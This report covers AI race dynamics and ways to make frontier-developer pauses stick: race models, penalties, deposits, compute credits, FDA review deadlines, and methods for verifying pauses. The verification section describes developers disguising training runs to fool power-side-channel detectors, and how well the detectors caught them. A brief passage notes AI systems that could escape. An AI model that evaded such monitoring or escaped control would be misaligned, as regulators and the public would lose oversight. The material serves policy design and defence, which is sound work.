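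Gan compares the race with a common rule, which sets one research share for all three developers to maximise their combined value.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Developers choose separately, without a contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
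| Common rule without a deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule without a deadline is close to a ban on capability research. With the 12-month limit, which is closer to what the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could manage, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

The difference between racing and the common rule comes from how much safety a month's delay must buy. Let V be the cumulative hazard that the whole industry avoids by slowing down for another month. Under the common rule, the industry accepts the month if V is at least the discount rate r, or 0.25%. A developer acting alone counts only its own share of the hazard and worries about losing the contest. With N developers, it accepts the month only if

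V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right side is 8.3%, or 33 times the requirement under the common rule. The contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3%. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer ignores the hazard to the other two developers' stakes.

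The racing speed and the 75% risk are both assumptions. Gan set the racing speed by choosing κ so that the developers would put 50% of their compute into research. His model therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it doesn't measure the contest between actual companies.

The contest's importance also depends on when it is removed in the calculation. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after developers already count all the hazard from their own research closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so the contest matters less when AI development is less dangerous.

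More developers make the race faster in this calibration. Two developers take 27.7 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five take 14.6 months, with an 81% chance. These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new developer brings its own hazard, research shares can fall, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

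If developers published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the pace of the common rule. But real publications are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

### When only one developer slows down

If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Most of this benefit comes from the restrained developer's own smaller hazard, which would lower the total to about 61% even if its rivals changed nothing.

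Less drastic restraint has the same problem. If one of the three developers cuts its research to 10% of compute, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do. A little restraint by one developer can also make its rivals speed up rather than slow down when the prize for leadership is small relative to the rest of a developer's value.

The benefit of acting alone would be even smaller if danger depended only on the most advanced developer, as in Fudenberg and Koh's September model. A developer level with its rivals would then not reduce the danger at all by slowing down while they continued. In Gan's model the hazards add up, so one fewer fast developer always helps. Which model is more realistic depends on the kind of accident. Hazards add up when several similar AI systems can each escape separately, but a danger that appears only at a new level of capability arrives with the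 first developer to reach it.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
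3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, it therefore doesn't change the race, because each developer can still choose its research share and a month's lead is worth as much as before. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each company would still set its own speed.

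The accord could also reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work. Gan tests this by requiring every developer to give 25% of its compute to safety research. If developers may still race, they put the remaining 75% into capability research and finish in about 16 months instead of 18. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1%.

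More productive safety research has a similar effect. If developers learned 25% more from it each month, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But they respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%.

Gan's conclusion about speed follows from assuming that the accord has no direct effect on research shares. The model leaves out the possibility that an audit might find a fault that leads a board to stop a training run. Audits could also help firms detect one another's progress, but the accord doesn't require firms to publish the results, so rivals may learn too little to respond.

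### Known danger and identical firms

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know the hazard and agree on it, but real estimates of the danger from AI differ widely. One sceptical firm can be enough to start a race. In the first example, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.03 a year values racing at 12.5 and pacing at 10, so it races even if its rival believes the hazard is 0.08.

Safety evaluations could help by giving the firms shared evidence. A bad result that convinced both firms that the hazard was above 0.05 would make pacing possible, and one that put it above 0.10 would give even a lone leader at the threshold a reason to slow down. A reassuring result could lead them to race. In the models, the firms don't learn about the hazard as they go, so the models can't be used to work out how many evaluations the firms would need or whether a firm would hide a bad result.

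The firms in the worked examples are also identical, unlike actual developers. Fudenberg and Koh partly relax this assumption by letting the firms' profits differ. Permanent pacing then requires each firm to prefer it to a race. Suppose joint progress is worth more to one firm, with a − b = 0.14 instead of 0.10. That firm prefers pacing only when the hazard exceeds 0.07. At a hazard of 0.06, its rival prefers pacing but it doesn't, so permanent pacing fails.

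People may not choose as consistently as the models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares human players with language models in a simplified race between AI companies. In each round, unsafe development earns more, but it adds to a risk that only the eventual winner faces. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The human players differed more from one another, while the language models tended towards extreme strategies. A laboratory game with small stakes can't predict what a company's board will do, but it is a reason to doubt results that depend on every player reasoning the same way.

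The models may also understate what firms and governments stand to lose. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only lost profits and ignore the deaths a disaster might cause. They point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about such losses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a game between two states in which the costs of racing to superintelligence can exceed the benefits of winning. When they do, self-interest can favour a moratorium.

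Finally, Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety progresses at a fixed speed, so firms in their model can't use a pause to speed it up. A real developer could move compute from capability research to safety. If this raised g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first example, the cutoffs would fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.04, and firms could sustain pacing at a much lower level of danger. This result depends on the hazard being constant above the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

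## Pricing and allocating pauses so that skipping does not pay

A developer that owes a pause can gain time on its rivals by skipping it. If it cares only about the money, it gains by skipping when

G > pF

Here G is the value of the time gained, p is the chance that someone detects and proves the breach, and F is the penalty. If a lead is worth $50 million a day, skipping a 14-day pause gains the developer $700 million. With p at 0.5, F has to exceed $1.4 billion.

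The daily value is an assumption, and the real value could be much higher. In Gan's model of three developers competing for leadership, finishing 14 days behind two tied rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 0.8 percentage points. That loss is worth $700 million if the prize is about $90 billion, and more if the prize is bigger. G also includes any income from chips that a pause would have left idle. A developer that takes the danger seriously would subtract the extra risk to itself from G, so one that thinks the danger is small has more reason to skip.

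A regulator can set a lower penalty if it can also take back the time a developer gained by skipping a pause. Suppose a developer caught skipping has to stop for 14 days while its rivals continue. It then loses G as well as the penalty F, so F only has to exceed G(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty if the developer keeps the time | Smallest penalty if it must give the time back |
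|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | $778 million | $78 million |
| 50% | $1.4 billion | $700 million |
| 20% | $3.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 5% | $14 billion | $13.3 billion |

Taking back the time a developer gained by skipping a pause helps a lot if detection is likely, but hardly at all otherwise. It may also be impossible if the developer has already used a stronger model to build the next one.

### Fines and market access

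The European Union's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has no general duty to pause training, so the cap is only a rough guide to how large a penalty lawmakers have been willing to set.

In the example, a fine of €15 million would offset less than half a day of the lead. A fine of 3% of turnover reaches $1.4 billion only for a company with a turnover of about $47 billion. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, and skipping would be profitable even if detection were certain. Because the Act uses the previous year's turnover, a company that triples its turnover in a year faces a maximum fine of only 1% of its current turnover.

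Losing access to a market can cost a company more than a fine. Under the Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company with a turnover of $50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, but 90 days without European sales would cost it about $2.5 billion in revenue (though less in profit). The exclusion can also last until the company completes the evaluation it skipped, whereas paying a fine leaves the model untested. But European customers would suffer too, so the company may doubt that the Commission would impose the exclusion. The company could also continue using the model for its own research elsewhere.

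*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme, so that only developers that accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Members would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests.

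This penalty works slowly, because a developer keeps the chips it already has. But if its rivals' compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a developer cut off for six months would end up with half as much as they had. That loss could far outweigh a two-week lead.

### Changing the price of compute

A government could also make pausing more attractive by changing what developers pay for compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how such price changes affect safety in a race. The results are a reason to be wary of small subsidies for careful developers.

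In the model, each developer decides how much compute to buy at a price r and how to divide it between performance and safety. With X_p for the compute spent on performance and X_s for the compute spent on safety, the results are

performance = B · X_p^β

safety = A · X_s^α · performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how much extra compute helps. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety.

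A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its safety level gives the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so a level of 9 means a 90% chance. In the main version any developer can cause a disaster, and in another version only the winner can. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 0. A disaster cancels the prize and costs developer i an amount d. All of them pay for their compute whatever happens. In the main version, if σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster and q is the chance of winning, a developer's expected payoff is

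σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve this with a formula, so they used a computer to find equilibria. The program starts with a guess for each developer's purchases, finds each developer's best response to the others, and repeats until no developer's choice changes. They accepted a general claim if it held for every set of values they tested, so their general claims are patterns observed in the model and have not been proved.

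The first claim is that when identical developers all face a single price, raising it makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster halves both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the chance rises to 92.7%, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 88.3%, because the loss of safety research matters more. A general tax on compute could therefore reduce safety, because it makes safety work more expensive too.

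They then let the government charge each developer a different price. A large enough discount for one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety without worrying about performance. This result assumes that the favoured developer only wants to win, and it doesn't strictly hold if that developer also wants more capable AI sooner for its own sake. Such a discount would also give one company control of the industry.

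A moderate discount can reduce overall safety, even if it goes to the more careful developer. In the model, one measure of a developer's care is the loss it expects from a disaster. A discount for the careful developer puts pressure on its rival, which cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not add enough safety to make up for this. A discount for the careless developer takes pressure off it. The careful developer then falls behind, but it is less willing to cut safety in response. For many of the values tested, subsidising the careless developer worked better.

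Another measure is how difficult a developer thinks safety is. In one example, two developers are equally good at safety research, but one overestimates this ability and so spends too little on safety. If it overestimates slightly, subsidising it may be the safer choice. If it thinks safety is trivially easy, the government should subsidise its more careful rival, because a win for the overconfident developer would be very dangerous. This last result holds only when the winner alone can cause a disaster.

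The developers can also differ in B, their productivity at improving performance. When θ is moderately high, a discount for the more productive developer is best, because it widens that developer's lead and lets it spend more on safety. At still higher values of θ, any 50% discount, the size tested, did more harm than good.

The model has no dates or pauses, and a developer gets its discount whatever it does. Jensen and colleagues suggest future work on contracts that give a developer cheaper compute in return for a promised level of safety. Such a contract would be closer to paying for a pause, since a developer that broke its promise would lose the discount.

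### Taxes when developers disagree about risk

A tax on capability research alone would avoid making safety work more expensive, but the tax authority would have to tell the two apart. It would also have trouble choosing a rate. Gan cites 2023 work by Guerreiro and others showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

Suppose, for example, that another month of capability research earns each of two developers $1 billion. One expects the added danger to cost it $600 million, and the other expects $100 million, so they expect net gains of $400 million and $900 million. A tax of $500 million a month would stop the first developer, but the second would pay it and continue. To stop both, the tax would have to exceed $900 million.

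A required pause stops both at once, provided that the penalty for skipping is high enough to deter the sceptic. Jensen and colleagues summarise an earlier model by Han and others, in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development both reduced risk under certain conditions, but only the taxes could hold back innovation more than was worthwhile.

### Stopping on the same dates

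Little research has been published on how to allocate pauses among AI developers, so the assessments of the six instruments below rest mostly on reasoning about incentives and use illustrative numbers. No government has tried any of the six on AI developers.

The simplest arrangement is a simultaneous pause, in which every developer stops on the same dates. The 2023 open letter called for this, and Alaga and Schuett proposed a version triggered by a failed test. Because no developer falls behind by pausing, cautious developers gain the most compared with pausing alone, and the leader keeps its lead.

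Skipping remains tempting, though, because a developer that secretly continues gains 14 days on everyone else. A developer can also plan around the pause so that it loses little work, for instance by finishing a training run just before the pause and scheduling maintenance during it. A regulator could make this harder by choosing the dates at random and announcing them a few days ahead, but that would leave customers, staff and evaluators less time to prepare.

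Simultaneous pauses are better suited to repairs than to outside evaluations. If four developers stop together and one outside team needs three weeks to test each model, the last result arrives after 12 weeks. The developers could instead take turns, each pausing for three weeks while the team tests its model. Each would lose the same amount of time over a year, but the last developer could benefit from the others' pauses and then refuse to take its own.

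### Deposits returned after evaluation

A deposit would make that refusal expensive. Each developer would pay it before the first pause and get it back once it had paused for its turn and the evaluators had finished. The regulator would already hold the penalty, so it wouldn't have to sue a company that might have run out of money or moved its assets by then.

To deter skipping, the deposit has to be as large as the fine it replaces, which is $1.4 billion in the first example. An honest developer loses only the use of the money. At an interest rate of 5%, holding $1.4 billion for 60 days costs about $11.5 million, less than the value of six hours of the assumed lead. A large company can easily afford that, but a small one may be unable to raise the deposit. An insurer could guarantee the deposit for a fee, and would then have its own reason to check that the company paused.

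If a developer gets its $1.4 billion deposit back only when its model passes, it has a strong incentive to train the model specifically to pass the test or to pressure the evaluators. It is better to return the deposit when the evaluation is complete, whatever the result, and to deal with a bad result under a separate rule. Developers could still submit a weaker model than the one they use, so evaluators have to be able to confirm that they are testing the model in use. There seems to be no detailed proposal for such deposits in AI.

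### Credits for developers who stop

A government could reward a pause with credits for computing time. The developer that pauses would gain directly, and its rivals would gain if it fell behind anyway. At the October 2026 price of $4.50 per chip-hour, the credits would have to cover 100,000 H100 chips for about nine weeks to make up for a $700 million loss. If the developer spent the credits on capability research, it could recover the progress it lost during the pause, and perhaps more.

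The government could restrict the credits to safety research or serving customers, but this wouldn't achieve much by itself. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A developer that got free chips for customers could move its own chips from customers to research, and its total research would rise. To prevent this, the government would also have to limit research on the developer's own chips. The results of Jensen et al. are another reason for caution, since a developer that volunteers to pause may be only somewhat more careful than its rivals.

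Credits can also pay for pauses that would have happened anyway. Commenters suspected that Anthropic's pretraining delay was a gap of this kind, and a developer may have a similar gap while it waits for new chips or finishes a data set. If a pause costs the government c per day and a fraction w of the paid days would have occurred without payment, each additional day of pausing costs

c/(1 − w)

If the government pays $50 million for each day of pause, and developers had already planned to pause on 60% of those days, each additional day costs it $125 million. The government could ask developers to register their training schedules months ahead and pay only for departures from them. But developers would then have a reason to register runs they never meant to start. The government could reject a registered run unless the developer had already reserved the chips and prepared the data, though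 a rich developer might find it worthwhile to do both.

Nobody has tested credits for pausing. The closest proposals are the discount contracts, which Jensen and his co-authors left for future work, and the 2025 idea of reserving new chips for developers that accept regulation.

### Staff who leave during a pause

Money paid to the company may not reach the people whose work stops. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* proposes paid time off to address this problem. Researchers who make models more capable tend to have high status, long records at their companies, and knowledge that rivals want. If many of them would leave during a pause, management has a strong reason not to start one. Those who left would also speed up developers that had not paused.

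The post, whose writer claims no inside knowledge of these companies, suggests warning staff early, keeping an up-to-date plan for moving them to other work, and offering paid time off. One commenter would give every employee a "pause role", a project to join if work stops. Another points out that shares in future profits lose much of their value if a company stops capability research, so staff paid mainly in cash stand to lose less from a pause.

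Keeping 1,000 researchers on the payroll at $1 million a year each costs about $38 million for a 14-day pause, less than the assumed value of one day of lead. Keeping them through a long pause is harder, because researchers also care about staying at the forefront of their field. Anthropic reassigned staff during its 2026 delay, but that doesn't show how many would stay through a longer one. An industry-wide pause makes leaving less attractive, since the main rivals have stopped too.

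### Tradable pause duties

Under a trading scheme, each developer would owe a number of paused days per year and could pay another developer to take over some of them. Suppose a paused day costs the leader $50 million and a developer far behind $5 million. If the leader pays $20 million a day to pass on 14 days, it saves a net $420 million and the other developer makes a net $210 million.

If a frontier developer can pay a weaker one to pause in its place, both companies gain, but the most capable model keeps improving untested. Trading pollution permits works because a tonne of a gas that spreads through the atmosphere does the same harm whoever emits it, but a paused day at a weak developer does not replace one at the frontier. Small companies could also sell pauses in training runs they never planned to carry out.

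A regulator could reduce the first problem by weighting each day by the model's capability, though developers would then dispute the weights. It would be safer to let developers trade only the dates of their pauses. A company in the middle of a large run could pay another to take an earlier evaluation slot, and both would still have to complete their full pause.

Existing proposals for AI permits have other aims. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and others in which countries cap the total production of compute and robots. Companies buy permits at auction and can trade them, and the state pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Evasion is relatively hard because companies need the permits before they build anything. The cap would slow the growth of compute, but it wouldn't make anyone wait for an evaluation.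 *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes trading to encourage efficiency, with accessibility and sustainability as its goals.

### Priority for evaluation slots

When developers have to queue for an evaluator and each day of waiting costs $50 million, a slot three weeks earlier is worth just over $1 billion. A regulator could sell early slots or give them to developers that had complied with previous pauses.

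An auction would probably give the first slot to a leading developer, which is useful if its model is also the most dangerous. Smaller companies would wait longer, because priority only changes the order of the queue. A developer could also buy a slot to delay a rival, then submit an unfinished model. The evaluator could discourage this by keeping the payment and sending the developer to the back of the queue. Giving priority to companies that complied in the past costs them no money, but newcomers have no record of compliance.

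Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, designed a related scheme:

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety score and bars any model that falls below it.
2. Each company decides how much to spend on its model's safety and submits the model.
3. The regulator pairs the models that pass at random.
4. The model with the higher score in each pair earns its company a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The other model may still go on sale.

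The scheme is an all-pay auction, meaning that the losers can't recover what they spent. With only a minimum score, a company has no reason to spend more than it takes to pass. The mathematical analysis shows that the bonus leads companies to aim above the minimum. In the designers' own experiments, compliance rose by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a simple minimum.

The scheme depends on a single safety score that rises when a company spends more. Bornstein and colleagues also assume that the company and the regulator test on similar data, which makes it easier to train a model for the test. For frontier models, a high score on known tests may be weak evidence about a danger that nobody has thought to test for. The scheme controls only the sale of models, not training or internal use. If the bonus is faster approval, the regulator shouldn't provide it by shortening the tests.

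### Levies that fund evaluators

Shortening queues requires more evaluators, and a levy on developers could pay for them. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's compute spending for 2026 would raise about $50 million, the assumed value of one day's lead. Shorter queues would benefit the public and every developer that has to wait for a result. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones raised a similar idea at the end of a 2025 paper, asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research.

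A levy doesn't punish developers for skipping pauses, so it has to accompany a rule that does. Developers could reduce what they owe by renting chips abroad or through a partner company. A larger concern is that evaluators who depended on fees from the companies they test might hesitate to report bad news or to take longer than planned. A public body could collect the fees and choose the evaluators, but companies might still demand quick results in return. Drug companies in the United States have paid fees in exchange for faster reviews since 1992.

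### Fees and deadlines in drug review

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hire more reviewers, and the FDA promises faster decisions. The deadline for standard drugs was originally 12 months, and Congress cut it to 10 in 1997. The deadline for priority drugs is six months. The FDA aims to meet these deadlines for 90% of new drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

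The deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. For standard drugs, the approval peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

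The evidence that the rush made drugs less safe is disputed. In March 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline were later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug label, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, which doesn't match the study's data.

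KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter corrected the figures that July. He admitted leaving out four or five warnings and said some were also missing from the FDA's own records. The new rates were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others. These rates represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so changing a few records can noticeably alter the result.

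In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues used more years of data and allowed for differences between diseases. They found that approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a later black-box warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that the final discussions of labels and risks had suffered.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this data set also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data and additional variables, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) later concluded, in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, that reviewers may be unable to foresee such problems from the data they have.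 If so, more time with the same data would not have helped.

Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. That comparison could miss harm limited to drugs approved just before a deadline. FDA economist Clark Nardinelli co-wrote all three papers that question the link, so those papers aren't independent of the agency whose decisions they defend.

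Evidence also suggests that rushing can do harm even without a formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that about 20% of approvals come in surges before the December holidays and that these drugs have more adverse effects. They attribute this to regulators rushing to meet internal targets. Regulators could therefore still have reason to rush even if fees were no longer tied to deadlines.

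Much of this doesn't carry over to AI. A drug company can't sell a new drug without approval, while most AI developers can release a model untested or use it internally. Developers can also keep training a model during its evaluation, whereas a drug stays the same during review. Even the FDA's shortest deadline, six months, is far longer than AI evaluators usually get, and drug reviewers have clinical trials and established methods. Nobody can recall model weights that thieves have copied, as the FDA can withdraw a harmful drug. There are also far too few frontier models for a statistical comparison like Carpenter's.

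The lesson about timing is more likely to apply, because it depends on how people respond to losing money for being late. A levy for AI evaluators should therefore not shrink when an evaluation overruns. The FDA began to relax its deadlines in spring 2008. Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* describes two further remedies by Cohen and his co-authors: spread approvals more evenly over time, or put some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. For AI, evaluators could apply the second remedy to models cleared during a rush. The developer would keep such a model out of capability research until another team had repeated the most important tests.

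## Checking that a pause is kept

A penalty for skipping a pause deters a developer only if someone is likely to detect the breach and prove it. The odds of detection and proof depend on what the developer has agreed to stop. Ordinary records can show that one training run has ended, but no meter on a chip can show whether the developer is using a model's answers to serve customers or to build the next model.

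### What an inspector has to see

Inspectors can most easily check that a named run has stopped. A run occupies known machines and saves checkpoints at regular intervals, so the scheduler's logs and the checkpoint dates would show whether it continued. Inspectors can also record the last checkpoint's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it later to confirm that training resumed from the same point.

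Checking that the compute has not moved to another run is harder. The inspector needs a full list of the developer's chips, including rented ones, and an account of what each one is doing. Most of the 2026 pauses stopped only some activities, so an inspector who found chips in use would still have had to tell permitted runs from prohibited ones.

If a minimum share of computing must go to customers, the inspector also has to check whom each computation served. A chip does much the same work for a customer as for one of the developer's own researchers, so the inspector has to match the work to customers' accounts and payments, then check that those customers are independent of the developer. To check the proposed bans on buying AI-generated data and training on customers' records, the inspector also has to trace where training data came from.

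The hardest rule to check is one that keeps newer models out of AI research, because someone has to look at what a model did and decide whether it counted as research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this "with some iteration". Anthropic's 14-day wait is one of these hard-to-check rules, though it is among the shortest restraints discussed so far.

In a pause agreed between countries, inspectors must also check that there are no undeclared data centres. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of this work, using satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications and records of chip sales.

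### Auditors and whistleblowers

An auditor with employee-like access, such as METR has at Anthropic, can compare a job's logs with the team's plans and ask the people who ran the job what it was for. Such auditors are especially useful for checking customer shares and research use, where chip measurements are not enough. The AI Futures Project would prefer auditors who work inside the company to those who only have a company laptop.

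According to the project, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to check compute shares if the penalties are harsh. A company can't easily redirect tens of thousands of chips without many employees knowing. But silence from employees is weaker evidence of compliance than a report from one of them is of a violation, since employees may be loyal, afraid or unaware of what another team is doing.

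IFP thinks domestic enforcement may not need new technology, because the government can threaten legal action. No such threat exists between the United States and China, and the two governments would first have to agree on the auditors. IFP expects that without better technology, they would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which keep billing records of who used which machines and for how long. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose identity checks like those in banking before customers get access, and reviews of compute logs afterwards. Such records could reveal rented chips that a developer had left out of its declaration. They show much less about what the chips computed, and they don't cover chips that a developer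 owns and runs itself.

The records would have to come from many countries. IFP reports a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its leading model, Kimi K3, on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. If the claim is right, inspectors who visited only data centres in China would have missed the training run.

A cloud company may be able to guess what a customer is doing from the size of a job, because large training runs use thousands of chips for many days. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate the feasibility of this method between states as low, because a government could in effect be the only customer.

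### Measuring power

Training and inference leave different traces in a chip's power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The main sign of training is a brief dip in the chip's power during the optimizer's update.

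The tests also covered four ways of disguising training. For three of them, a detector not trained on that disguise caught at least 99% of the recordings. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer that escaped detection would still lose some of the time it hoped to gain.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector that is trained only on the operator's declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training during a day of testing, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if the same rate held for 100,000 chips with a probe each, inspectors would receive about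 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or investigate only a sample of the alarms.

The detector also depends on accurate recordings of the declared work. Leaving out a permitted activity causes false alarms, which soon reveal the mistake. But if the recordings include prohibited training, the detector may later miss such training without any warning. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recordings closely.

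Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Neither tested reinforcement learning, much of which is inference. Power readings may help confirm that training has stopped, but they can't identify who receives a model's answers.

Chips also report their power use, temperature and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used such reports to detect training on nine types of GPU, and Kimpson gives the accuracy as 98%. This method needs no probe, but the operator controls the software that produces the reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes timing and memory measurements that don't depend on trusted software in the chip. These measurements give statistical signs that a chip is working, but not enough information for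 an inspector to identify the work.

### Network taps and repeated calculations

Inspectors could also tap the connections between servers to copy some of the data that passes through them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider these taps somewhat less difficult to install than taps between a chip and its memory. Connections between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second instead of terabytes, and their designs are more open. But inspectors would see less of what each chip does.

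The taps would record random samples of what goes into and comes out of the chips. Inspectors could then repeat some of the declared calculations on machines they trust and compare the results. If a fraction f of the recorded work is not what the operator declared, the chance of finding at least one false sample among n is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the work is falsely declared, checking 300 random samples gives a 95% chance of finding some of it, however large the data centre is. This assumes that the samples cover everything the chips do and that repeating a calculation always exposes a false declaration. Results of the same calculation on different hardware rarely match exactly, so inspectors would have to allow small differences.

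Repeating calculations exposes secrets, because inspectors need the model and data. IFP describes automatic checks, run on machines that reveal only whether the results match. It also describes AI inspectors that would read sensitive records, answer a question such as whether the company broke the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. An AI inspector could in principle judge whether a newer model was doing research, but both sides would have to trust its judgement.

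### Meters, licences and proofs

Chip-level metering would measure how much computing a chip does. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data transfers, which regulators could adapt. One design adds small security circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, that count down a computing allowance as the chip works. Another puts a second processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor every instruction and data transfer. An allowance could enforce a slowdown as well as a pause, but regulators couldn't tell from the count alone what the computing was for.

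*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that need a time-limited licence to run. An authority could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence, without sending it a command. If licences last 30 days and expire on dates spread evenly through the month, the average chip runs for another 15 days after the authority decides on a pause. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but a fault at the authority could then disable chips that hospitals or banks depend on. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an estimate that convincing prototypes of such hardware would take about 18 months of concerted work.

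Developers could also prove claims about their workloads. With attestation, a protected part of a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. Nvidia already sells a version of this in its Confidential Computing system, though IFP wants a more robust one for checking agreements. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. IFP proposes prizes for faster cryptographic proofs of AI workloads. Both methods can support claims about declared work, but inspectors still need the list of chips to know that no undeclared work is running elsewhere.

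| Means | What it can establish | Stage |
|---|---|---|
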